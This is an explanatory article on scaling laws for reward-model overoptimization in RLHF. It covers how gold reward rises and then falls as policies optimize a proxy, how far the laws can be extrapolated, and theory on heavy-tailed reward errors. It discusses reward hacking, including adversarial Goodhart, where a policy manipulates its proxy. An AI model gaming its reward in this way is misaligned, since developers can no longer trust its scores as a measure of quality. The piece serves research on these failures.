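# Extrapolating Reward Overoptimization Scaling Laws to Frontier Models and Long Reinforcement Learning Runs

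## What do the scaling laws say, and how were they measured?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model toward qualities, such as helpfulness, that nobody can write down as a formula. Developers start with a model that has been trained to predict text and then fine-tuned on example answers from human writers. People compare pairs of the model's responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use those choices to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number estimating how much people would like the response. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses earn higher numbers. Researchers call the language model being adjusted the policy, and the model it started from the reference policy.

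The reward model only approximates human judgment, so its score is a proxy reward. Raising the score usually improves the responses for a while and then makes them worse, even as the score keeps climbing. This is an example of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Overoptimization is the regime in which further gains in proxy reward lower true quality. It differs from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. Lambert explains in *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF that an overoptimized policy gets better at earning the score, even on held-out data. However, a higher score no longer reflects what users want.

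Evidence for this rise and fall was mostly anecdotal until 2022, when Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They found that two short formulas, the scaling laws discussed here, described it well. The formulas come from models that are small by today's standards, so applying them to a frontier model is an extrapolation.

### How far a policy has moved

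The formulas need a number for how much optimization a policy has undergone. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy π and the reference policy π₀. Take a response y that the trained policy gives to a prompt x, divide its probability under π by its probability under π₀, take the natural logarithm, and average over many such responses:

KL = average of log [ π(y given x) / π₀(y given x) ], with y drawn from π

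KL is measured in nats and is zero when the two policies are identical. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* considers the simple case of drawing responses from the reference policy until one lands in a chosen set, then returning that one. The KL of this procedure is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a single draw lands in the set. One nat therefore corresponds to a probability of 37%, and 10 nats to a probability of about 1 in 22,000.

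Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimize a proxy. For each prompt one draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. No weights change. This is roughly like taking the top 1/n of the distribution, which would cost log n nats, and the exact value is a little lower:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Drawing 1,000 samples per prompt gives a divergence of about 5.9 nats, and drawing 60,000 gives about 10. Each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples, which makes large divergences impractical. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used about 700 GPU hours to draw and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and reached 8.4 nats.

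Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm in the 2022 study, changes the policy's weights instead. The policy generates a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes a small update that raises the probability of responses that scored well. Each cycle starts from the updated policy, so the changes accumulate. Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the policy close to its starting point. Gao and colleagues set that penalty to zero in nearly all their runs after finding that it did not improve gold reward at a given KL. Without the penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

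The formulas use the distance d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one. This choice follows *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which found that the reward model's score rose almost linearly with the square root of KL. This is plausible because when a policy changes by a small amount δ, average reward changes in proportion to δ, while KL, which has its minimum of zero where the policies coincide, grows in proportion to δ². Reward should then grow in proportion to the square root of KL. Bai and colleagues took the linear trend as a sign that most of their RLHF training involved only small changes to the policy. The argument does not establish that the trend continues for larger changes.

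*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used KL partly by convention. When a reader of the forum post announcing the paper objected that KL is not a true distance, the paper's first author, posting as leogao, replied that earlier work had used it and that the analysis did not require a true distance.

### The 2022 experiment

Measuring overoptimization directly would require people to judge responses at many points along a training run. Gao and colleagues considered this too expensive, because each point needs many labels to detect small effects, and fitting a curve takes many points. They used a model to judge the responses instead.

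The policy came from OpenAI's GPT-3 family and had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs. Before optimization, it was fine-tuned for two passes on the human demonstrations from InstructGPT, OpenAI's earlier project on instruction following. The prompts were general instructions like those in InstructGPT. The researchers froze InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and used it as the gold reward model. For the experiment, they defined its score, the gold reward, as true quality.

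Next the policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the researchers labeled the response with the higher gold reward as the preferred one. They always chose the higher-scoring response because an earlier attempt at sampling the labels had given noisier results. Of the resulting 100,000 synthetic comparisons, they held out 10% to check the reward models and used the other 90,000 to train proxies ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They left out two smaller proxies that did barely better than chance. They then optimized the policy against each proxy, by best-of-n and by PPO, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold reward model. To make the scores comparable, they shifted every reward model so that the starting policy averaged zero, and rescaled the gold scores to a variance of one.

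One example in the paper shows selection against a weak proxy. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters and the proxy had 12 million, and the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes full of sharp debris, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold reward model at −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a confident definition of a pothole, and the gold reward rose back to 0.55. Results for single prompts are this erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

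The design makes measurement cheap and unlimited, but it captures only how far a small reward model falls short of the larger one that labeled its data, not how far the labels fall short of what people want. leogao wrote on the forum that this second mismatch plausibly contains most of the difficulty of specifying a good objective. The peer-reviewed version, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, adds that the synthetic method yields only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably worsens as the proxy approaches the gold reward model in size. The labels are also unrealistically clean. Human annotators agree with each other only about 60 to 75% of the time, so Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels in their version of the experiment. They used open models, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter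 gold reward model, and still found that gold reward rose and then fell. The pattern is evidently not specific to OpenAI's models, though both experiments were at about the same scale.

### The two formulas

For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found that gold reward R follows a parabola in d:

R(d) = d (α − β d)

For reinforcement learning with PPO, a logarithm replaces the second d:

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

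The researchers fitted the constants α and β separately for each method. Dividing both sides by d gives R/d, the gold reward per unit of distance. In best-of-n, R/d starts at α and falls by β for each unit of distance. In reinforcement learning, it equals α at d = 1 and falls by β each time d grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. So α sets how much optimization raises the gold reward at first, and β sets how quickly R/d falls and becomes negative.

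The gold-reward curve peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning, so the reinforcement learning peak grows exponentially with α/β. With invented values, raising α/β from 3 to 4 moves the best-of-n peak from d = 1.5 to d = 2, but it moves the reinforcement learning peak from d of about 7 to about 20, or from a KL of 55 nats to about 400.

Both formulas are empirical. The authors tried several shapes and kept the ones that fitted best, and they chose the best-of-n form before running their largest experiment, which used 60,000 samples. They acknowledge that the reinforcement learning form must be wrong very near the start, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) makes the slope finite but extrapolated substantially worse. A power law, d(α − β d^γ), also has a finite slope there but requires fitting one more constant, and the best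 fits had a γ so small that the curve was close to the logarithmic one.

Later data have not singled out the logarithm either. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, fitted the same formula to methods that learn from preference data without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, which Gao and colleagues use for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the formula. These two curves can still diverge beyond the measured range.

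The laws also describe only the gold reward. Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which kept growing roughly in line with d, and their fits underestimated it at larger KL. In a real training run, developers can measure the proxy reward and the KL at every step. To estimate true quality from these, they would need α and β for their own reward model, which requires a gold standard of some kind.

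### What the coefficients depend on

The best evidence for calling these curves laws is how regularly their coefficients change with the size of the proxy. With the policy and the amount of data held fixed, α and β for best-of-n both change smoothly and approximately logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α works for every proxy size, and only β changes. In both methods, β shrinks as the proxy grows. Lambert describes the resulting curves as peaking later and declining more gently for larger proxies. Because the trends are smooth, researchers can fit them on small reward models and predict the peak gold reward for a larger one.

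With the proxy fixed at 12 million parameters, more comparisons gave higher gold reward and less overoptimization, but α and β followed less regular trends than they did for proxy size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Four passes over the same data left the gold reward unchanged, while a single pass over four times as much data raised it substantially. There was weak evidence that proxies with the same held-out loss are equally robust to optimization, regardless of how they reached that loss. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study did not identify an explicit law for dataset size, so extrapolations to reward models with far more preference data have less support than extrapolations to ones with more parameters.

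Gao and colleagues interpreted the two coefficients using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart effects. They connected α with the mildest type, regressional Goodhart, in which the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, so selecting high scores selects partly for noise. If quality and noise are both normally distributed, true quality rises by a fixed fraction of the rise in the proxy, equal to the variance of quality divided by the total variance. That fraction is always positive, so this kind of noise can slow the gains but never reverse them. Gao and colleagues attributed the decline in true quality mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the policy's responses drift away from those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length far past the point where it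 helps. On this reading, β measures how badly the reward model fails on unfamiliar responses, and it falls as the proxy gets larger because larger proxies are more robust.

The fits do not depend on this explanation. A commenter on the forum post saw no reason why the effects should separate so neatly into two terms. leogao partly agreed, saying that some of the regressional effect can be isolated cleanly but "the rest is a bit blurry".

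### Three extrapolations

Using the laws to forecast a frontier training run means extrapolating beyond the 2022 measurements in three directions, one of which is policy size. The study compared only two policy sizes. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, and leogao described the evidence on policy size as "very preliminary".

Another is KL itself. Reinforcement learning moves a policy much further than best-of-n does, by roughly a factor of ten in KL on Lambert's reading of the 2022 plots, and newer training methods may not limit KL at all. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe for training models that reason at length before answering, drops the KL penalty, arguing that such a policy can move far from its starting point and doesn't need to stay close. It also replaces the learned reward model with a verifiable reward, a program that checks the final answer, so it differs from the 2022 setting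 in two ways.

KL rises with the number of training steps in runs without a KL penalty. With a strong enough penalty, though, KL levels off while training continues, and the policy can spend thousands more steps at about the same KL, during which it could find new ways to raise its score. Neither formula includes the number of steps, so both predict the same gold reward throughout those steps.

The table sets the range of the 2022 study beside that of the open-model experiment.

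| Extrapolation | Gao and colleagues (2022) | Coste and colleagues (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Larger policies | 1.2B and 6B parameters | 1.4B parameters |
| Larger KL | Best-of-n: about 10 nats. PPO: range shown in plots, no maximum stated in the text | Best-of-n: about 8.4 nats. PPO: most runs below 150 nats |
| More steps | Shown in plots, no count stated in the text | 3,000 PPO steps, or 6,000 with the largest proxy |

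All three directions assume that a stronger or longer-trained policy fails the way a weak one does, only further along the curve. Gao and colleagues did not claim this. The classification they borrowed includes another category, adversarial Goodhart, in which the policy manipulates the proxy. They thought their models were too weak to do that and did not expect their measurements to capture it. They found it entirely plausible that machine learning systems would one day be capable enough, and wrote that the laws may then break down: "we advise caution when using these results for extrapolation". The main text of the 2023 version omits that passage, but its suggestions for future work keep a shorter remark that adversarial Goodhart may come with "phase changes that break the trends seen in this paper".

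## What do the fitted curves predict beyond the measured range?

A formula with two adjustable constants can follow many smooth rises and falls, so a close fit is weak evidence about points further out. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), which fits formulas to the loss of models trained on limited data, argues that a fitted law is useful for extrapolation, not interpolation. Its own family of formulas had the lowest error in every comparison on the data used to set the constants, but lost one of nine comparisons to older formulas when the researchers held out random points. Holding out random points is still an easy test, because measured points surround each held-out point. A forecast for a long training run needs a harder test, in which all the held-out points lie at larger KL than the fitted ones.

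### The held-out tests

Gao and colleagues tested extrapolation for best-of-n. They chose the parabola after seeing results for n up to 1,000, a KL of about 6 nats. They then drew up to 60,000 responses per prompt, reaching about 10 nats, and compared the new results with curves fitted only to the earlier data. They consider this a successful advance prediction, since they had seen no data past 6 nats when they chose the formula.

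The test could have failed. For example, if a parabola peaks at 9 nats, a logarithmic curve that matches it at 1 and 6 nats is about 11% too high at 10 nats. Averaging over many prompts might well reveal an error of that size.

But the test extended the distance d only from 2.4 to 3.2, a factor of 1.3, even though it used 60 times as many samples. PPO runs can reach 100 nats, but best-of-n would need about e^101, or 7 × 10^43, samples per prompt to get there, so no best-of-n experiment will test the parabola at that distance.

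Even 10 nats is an upper bound. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the usual expression, log n − (n − 1)/n, never understates the KL of best-of-n but can overstate it by any amount. Their example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n returns the better output almost every time, so the true KL levels off at log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the expression keeps growing. The expression is accurate when every response is so improbable that n draws rarely contain duplicates. That is a safe assumption for long answers but not for prompts with an obvious two-word answer, where 60,000 samples may have extended d by less than a factor of 1.3.

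For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the logarithmic formula to the low-KL part of their results and compared the resulting curves with the higher-KL results. This is weaker evidence, because they had chosen the formula by experimenting with the full set of curves, including the high-KL data, and had rejected log(1 + d) because it extrapolated badly. They plot the comparison but don't report a numerical error.

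The researchers had less success fitting the proxy reward. Under best-of-n, its plot against d looks straight but bends slightly, so a linear formula fit poorly, and they found no satisfactory alternative. Developers therefore cannot use the formulas to forecast the gap between a policy's proxy score and its true quality, even for the models in the study.

Some of the difficulty also arises more generally, when predicting the best score among many responses from a much smaller sample. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) attempts this and notes that it requires an assumption about the upper tail of the score distribution. The paper assumes a Gaussian tail, for which the expected maximum of n draws grows roughly with the square root of log n, which is nearly linear in d. If the tail were exponential, the maximum would grow with log n, which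 is nearly d². A small sample contains few responses from the upper tail, so it is hard to tell from the sample which assumption is correct.

### The curves in units of their peak

Measuring distance and reward relative to the peak removes both constants from each formula and leaves only its shape. Let x be d divided by the distance at which gold reward peaks. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at log d = α/β − 1, where the gold reward has risen by β times the peak distance. Dividing the formula by this peak gain gives

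gain / peak gain = x (1 − log x)

The same steps for the best-of-n parabola give

gain / peak gain = 2x − x²

The power law that Gao and colleagues considered for reinforcement learning, d(α − β d^γ), becomes x(1 + γ − x^γ)/γ. This is the parabola when γ = 1 and approaches the logarithmic curve as γ shrinks toward zero, so both formulas belong to one family. The table includes a curve between the two. Negative values mean the policy is worse than it was before optimization.

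| Distance relative to peak (x) | KL relative to peak | Logarithmic (reinforcement learning) | Power law, γ = 0.5 | Parabola (best-of-n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 1.2 | 1.44 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | −0.30 | −1.4 | −3 |
| 10 | 100 | −13 | −33 | −80 |

Between half the peak distance and 1.2 times the peak distance, the curves differ by at most a tenth of the peak gain. At twice the peak distance, the logarithmic curve still predicts 61% of the peak gain, while the parabola predicts none. At ten times the peak distance, the logarithmic curve predicts a loss of 13 times the peak gain and the parabola predicts a loss of 80 times. If an experiment stops soon after the peak, all three curves fit its data tolerably, so a developer cannot use those data to determine which loss to expect.

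A long training run could reach ten times the peak distance (x = 10). In the 2022 runs without a KL penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If that relation continued, a policy would reach x = 10 after ten times as many steps as it took to reach the peak.

### Predicting the peak from earlier data

The table assumes the location of the peak is known. A developer who wants to stop before the peak has to predict it from α and β, and for reinforcement learning the prediction is very sensitive to both. The KL at the peak is exp(2(α/β − 1)), which is about 55 nats when α/β = 3. It rises to about 106 nats if β is 10% lower and falls to about 32 if β is 10% higher. For best-of-n, the same 10% reduction in β raises the KL at the peak by only 23%.

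An error in β can also change whether the curve predicts a net gain or a net loss in gold reward. With α/β = 3, gold reward returns to its starting value at about 400 nats. If β is 10% lower, it returns at about 790 nats. Between those two values, the first fit predicts that the policy is worse than it was before training, and the second predicts that it is still better.

For small errors, each 1% error in β moves the peak KL by about 2α/β percent, so the sensitivity grows with α/β. At α/β = 5, lowering β by 10% raises the peak KL from about 3,000 nats to about 9,000. Larger reward models had smaller β in the 2022 study, so the forecast is least precise for the reward models most resistant to overoptimization.

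The roughly logarithmic decline of β with proxy size must eventually slow. If each tenfold increase in parameters kept lowering β by a similar amount, β would reach zero, where the formula has no peak. For still larger proxies, β would be negative and predicted gold reward would grow faster than distance without limit. The measurements stop at proxies of 3 billion parameters and do not show where the decline slows.

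Choosing the wrong formula can move the predicted peak more than a 10% error in β does. Suppose gold reward really follows the logarithmic formula with α = 3 and β = 1, and a researcher has data only from d = 1 to d = 3 (1 to 9 nats). The next table shows what other formulas predict if they match the true values at both ends of that range.

| Formula | Largest error between 1 and 9 nats | Predicted KL at peak | Predicted KL where the gain returns to zero |
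|---|---|---|---|
| d(α − β log d), the true curve | 0 | 55 nats | 403 nats |
| d(α − β log(1 + d)) | 2% | 23 nats | 151 nats |
| d(α − β d) | 6% | 10 nats | 42 nats |

This example uses invented numbers, but it may explain why log(1 + d) extrapolated "substantially worse" in the 2022 study despite being almost the same function as log d at large d. If its constants are chosen so that its peak matches the true one, it stays close even at ten times the peak distance, where it predicts a loss of 15 times the peak gain and the true loss is 13 times. Most of its error comes from misplacing the peak. A run that has already passed its peak therefore allows a much better forecast than one that is still improving, though a developer would prefer to have the forecast before the peak.

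### How well the data separate the formulas

Later studies have fitted the logarithmic formula to other training methods, and their results mostly show that it is hard to single out one curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. It used three training objectives, including direct preference optimization (DPO), each at seven strengths of the constraint that keeps the policy near the reference policy. GPT-4 judged how often each policy's summaries beat those in the dataset. A quadratic in KL fitted clearly worse than the logarithmic formula, while the parabola fitted nearly as well.

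Data from the rising side of the curve can rule out a quadratic in KL that starts from zero, because it has only 44% of its peak gain at half the peak distance, compared with 75% for the parabola and 85% for the logarithmic curve. The parabola and the logarithmic curve are harder to tell apart. Each evaluation used 256 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If the win rate rises by 20 points at its peak, the two curves differ by only 2 points at half the peak distance, 3 points at one and a half times the peak distance, and 12 points at twice the peak distance. Combining many measurements reduces the noise, but fitting both formulas to the same data also brings the curves closer together.

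*RePO* (2025) gives another reason not to infer much from a good fit. Its preference-learning method uses no reference model, so the paper does not compute a KL. It replaces d with the average margin by which the policy favors the preferred response over the rejected one, and reports that the logarithmic formula still accurately describes the relationship with GPT-4 win rates. The argument that reward should grow with the square root of KL does not apply to this margin. If the formula fits anyway, its success elsewhere may be due more to its ability to fit many curves that rise and then fall than to d being the right variable.

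Extrapolating to more preference data has a milder version of the same problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the peak gold reward each model allowed under best-of-n, with n up to 8,192. For a 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, a curve in the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variance across ten models. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, and a statistical test did not distinguish the two. Log M fit slightly better with noisy labels, but tests on larger proxies with clean labels favored the square root.

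These two curves diverge slowly. If both pass through the same values at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, increasing the data another thousandfold would add 85% as much gain as the whole measured range on the square-root curve, and 111% as much on the other. A developer could plan around that difference. The gold-reward curves are harder to extrapolate because each is a growing gain minus a growing loss, so a small error in either term becomes large relative to the result when the two nearly cancel.

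Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) present the formula in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* as a summary of the runs they had, not a prediction for new ones. They trained creative-writing policies against judges, which are language models that read two stories and pick the better one, and used a larger judge as the gold standard. Across 16 configurations, the formula, which uses policy size, judge size and judge type, explained 95% of the variance in the gold ratings. They decline to derive a quantitative relationship between KL and quality, because their surviving KL records had been smoothed and some had become negative. When they varied the strength of DPO's constraint, the weakest setting gave the highest gold rating, so the sweep does not show where weakening the constraint further would start to lower the rating.

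### Where the formulas have to fail

Neither formula can be right at every distance. The logarithmic one fails near the start, where its slope is infinite. That may seem irrelevant to long runs, but it matters if a long run consists of many short ones. Developers often collect fresh comparisons during training and fit a new reward model to the current policy's responses. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for k such rounds, each covering a distance of d/k. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The total gold reward is then

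R = d (α − β log d + β log k)

The fitted curve predicts that each additional round helps, without limit. With α/β = 3 and a total distance of 20, a single round gains almost nothing over the starting policy. Ten rounds gain about six times as much as the best possible single round, and a hundred rounds gain about twelve times as much. The gain grows because each round starts again on the steep early part of the curve. The authors accept that this result can hold only up to some number of rounds and that the law should break down below some minimum distance, which they did not determine.

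Both formulas fall without limit at large distances, and Gao and colleagues note that the β term implies this unbounded loss. Their gold reward model could not have produced one, because responses have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them and one has the lowest gold reward. The policy's average gold reward cannot go below that value, so the measured curve would have to flatten eventually even if the formula were accurate well past the peak. The extrapolated losses of 13 and 80 times the peak gain in the first table may therefore be larger than the gold reward model can produce.

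Far enough past the peak, the fitted curves predict win rates below 0%, which are impossible. If a policy starts at 40% and peaks at 60%, the logarithmic curve does this beyond about 4.3 times the peak distance, and the parabola beyond about 2.7 times. Win rates also have a ceiling. Beirami and colleagues showed that best-of-n beats the reference policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time, as judged by the reward used for selection. This limit is already 99% at n = 100, and increasing n to 60,000 raises it by less than one percentage point.

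Reward and win rate cannot both follow the same formula over a wide range. In the standard model of preferences, the probability that one response beats another is an S-shaped function of the difference in their rewards. The function is almost straight near the middle, so a formula that fits reward there will fit win rate about as well. Further out, the function flattens, and a policy that is clearly worse than its opponent and one that produces gibberish can both have win rates close to zero. We can then no longer tell from the win rate whether gold reward has leveled off or is still falling.

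## What does theory say about gold reward at very large KL?

Measurements near the peak don't determine gold reward at very large KL, and both fitted formulas fail there. Theorists instead make an assumption about the reward model's error (the proxy reward minus the gold reward) and work out what strong optimization does to gold reward. Depending on the assumption, gold reward keeps growing, levels off, returns to its starting value or falls below it.

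An inaccurate proxy need not cause gold reward to decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy equal to the gold reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but doesn't change the ranking, so best-of-n still picks the best response. Gold reward declines only if the proxy's errors favor the wrong responses.

### Independent, normally distributed error

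In the regressional Goodhart model of Gao and colleagues, gold reward and an independent error are both normally distributed, and gold reward always rises with proxy reward. We can restate this in terms of KL. The policy with the highest average proxy reward at a given KL multiplies the probability of each response by an exponential function of its proxy reward. For normal rewards, this raises gold reward by

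gain = ρ σ √(2 KL)

where σ is the standard deviation of gold reward across the reference policy's responses and ρ is the correlation between gold and proxy reward. The gain is a straight line in d, like either fitted formula with β set to zero. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured therefore requires a different error distribution or another Goodhart effect.

The assumption that rewards are normally distributed also becomes very strong at large KL. If half of the proxy's variance is error, the formula predicts that gold reward will rise by 10 standard deviations at 100 nats. The optimized policy's average response would have a proxy reward 14 standard deviations above the reference policy's mean. No sample from the reference policy is large enough to show whether rewards are still normal that far out.

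### A ceiling set by the preference data

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* adds the amount of preference data to the theory. It imagines a large pool of possible responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response in the pool a candidate answer with probability p. A higher p means that a response from the training comparisons is more often relevant to a new prompt. The reference policy chooses among the candidates without knowing their rewards, so it averages μ. The trained policy has the results of M comparisons and can move at most K nats from the reference policy. Its average gold reward exceeds μ by at most

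gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof derives a limit from K and another from M, and the smaller one applies.

The limit from K uses a standard inequality. For any quantity f, the average of f under the new policy is at most the KL plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the reference policy. Let f be t times the gold reward's excess over μ, where t is any positive number. Under the reference policy the gold reward is normal, so the logarithm equals t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

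gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t. The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The limit from M comes from counting responses. M comparisons cover at most 2M different responses and give no information about the others, whose expected reward stays at μ. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are candidates for a given prompt. Even with access to their exact rewards, a policy could do no better than choose the best of them, or an uncompared response if they were all below μ. The expected maximum of N independent normal rewards exceeds their mean by at most σ√(2 log N), and here N = 1 + 2pM, with the uncompared response counted as one more option.

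The ceiling stops rising once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), so that value is the largest useful KL budget. This budget grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. The table uses an invented value of p = 0.01.

| Comparisons (M) | Largest useful KL | Maximum gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7.6 nats | 3.9σ |
| 1 million | 9.9 nats | 4.5σ |
| 1 billion | 16.8 nats | 5.8σ |

Each tenfold increase in data adds about 2.3 nats. Using 100 nats, which PPO runs can reach, would take about 10^45 comparisons. Raising p to its maximum of 1 adds only 4.6 nats to each row.

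The limit from K applies however good the reward model is, so it also constrains the fitted formulas. If gold reward is normal under the reference policy, the gain cannot exceed √2 σ per unit of distance. This rules out the accelerating growth that a negative β would imply. It also rules out the unlimited gains that the logarithmic formula predicts from splitting a fixed distance into more and more rounds.

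The paper also constructs a case where the gain is within a factor of √2 of the ceiling for very large K and p√M. The M comparisons cover every pair among about √(2M) responses, which reveals their full ranking, and the policy then picks the best candidate its KL budget allows. With less data, the guarantee is much weaker. For p = 0.01 and 100,000 comparisons, it uses 1.5 nats instead of the 7.6 nats in the table and multiplies the result by an unspecified constant.

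Gold reward never falls in this construction because the proxy is the expected gold reward given the comparisons, so any policy's average proxy reward equals its average gold reward. Real reward models can overrate responses they have little data about, and optimization then makes those responses more likely. The theorem bounds the gain from such a reward model but does not describe how gold reward falls.

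The theory also makes the strong assumption that rewards are independent, so knowing that one response is good does not help predict whether a similar one is. Real reward models are useful because they generalize to responses outside their training data. The theory represents this generalization only through p, which nobody has measured, so developers cannot use the table to set a KL budget for a real training run.

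### How far the experiments test the ceiling

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model from Nvidia's Nemotron family. The researchers sampled 600 responses from Qwen3-4B-Instruct for each of 1,000 prompts and paired the responses to make the comparisons. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these comparisons, then measured peak gold reward on 128 new prompts.

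With clean labels, the predicted curve in √(log M) explained 97 to 99% of the variance in peak gold reward across the three proxy sizes. With noisy labels, about a third of which disagreed with the gold reward model's ranking, it explained about 95 to 96%. The researchers fitted both the slope and the intercept, so the fits do not test the size of the ceiling. The fits also barely distinguish the predicted shape from a curve in log M. The theory's normality assumption does not hold exactly, since the gold scores had a longer tail on the low side for all four prompts the researchers examined.

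The researchers optimized against the proxies by best-of-n and by reweighting a fixed set of responses to favor those with high proxy reward, without training a policy. With 8,192 responses per prompt, best-of-n reached a nominal KL of 8.0 nats, and reweighting could not exceed 9.0. Both are below the 10 nats that Gao and colleagues reached with best-of-n. The fits use only the highest point of each gold-reward curve, so they provide no evidence about the curve's shape at larger KL. The paper leaves policy training and human preferences to future work.

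### Heavy-tailed error

A very high proxy score can come from a very good response or a very large error in the proxy. Which is more likely depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, and power laws such as 1/t³ are heavy-tailed.

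*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can earn arbitrarily high proxy reward at arbitrarily small KL if the proxy is heavy-tailed under the reference policy. The policy can do this by moving a small amount of probability onto extremely high-scoring responses. For example, it could score above 1,000 on 1% of responses, or above 1 million on 0.001%. Either change adds at least 10 to the average proxy reward, and the table gives the KL each one requires.

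| Probability of a score above t under the reference policy | 1% of responses above 1,000 | 0.001% of responses above 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ (heavy tail) | 0.15 nats | 0.0003 nats |
| e^(−t) (light tail) | 9.9 nats | 10 nats |

With the heavy tail, the policy can achieve the same gain in proxy reward with almost no KL by using rarer and more extreme responses. It behaves like the reference policy nearly all the time, so its average gold reward hardly changes, provided that gold reward is light-tailed. A KL penalty cannot prevent this, because the KL is close to zero. Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic Goodhart, although gold reward only fails to improve and need not fall below its starting value.

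The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may find different ones. Kwa and colleagues think proxy reward and KL are more likely to both keep growing during training, which could still improve gold reward. They also point out that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the problem. However, bounding the reward causes problems when true quality is heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to avoid a huge loss.

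*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing KL with a Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to responses whose probability has increased enormously. In the heavy-tailed row above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 11.5 nats for the first change and 18.4 for the second, while KL falls almost to zero. Limiting this divergence therefore does limit proxy reward. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with searches for high-scoring token sequences, a Rényi penalty kept proxy and gold reward more closely aligned than a KL penalty did.

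Kwa and colleagues also analyzed selecting only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold. If the error is independent of gold reward and sufficiently heavy-tailed, the average gold reward of the selected responses returns to the reference policy's average. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and gold reward has no upper limit, gold reward grows without limit. In the intermediate case, where the error is exponential, gold reward plateaus.

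The next table shows how these cases diverge. Gold reward is normal, the error is independent of it, and both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each entry is the average gold reward of responses with the given proxy reward.

| Error distribution | Proxy reward 2 | Proxy reward 4 | Proxy reward 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Exponential | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Heavy-tailed (Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

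At a proxy reward of 2, the heavy-tailed proxy looks best, so a developer who measured gold reward only up to that point would have no warning that it later becomes the worst of the three. All three proxies have the same variance and the same overall correlation with gold reward, so neither statistic would distinguish them.

### Optimization over a very large space of outcomes

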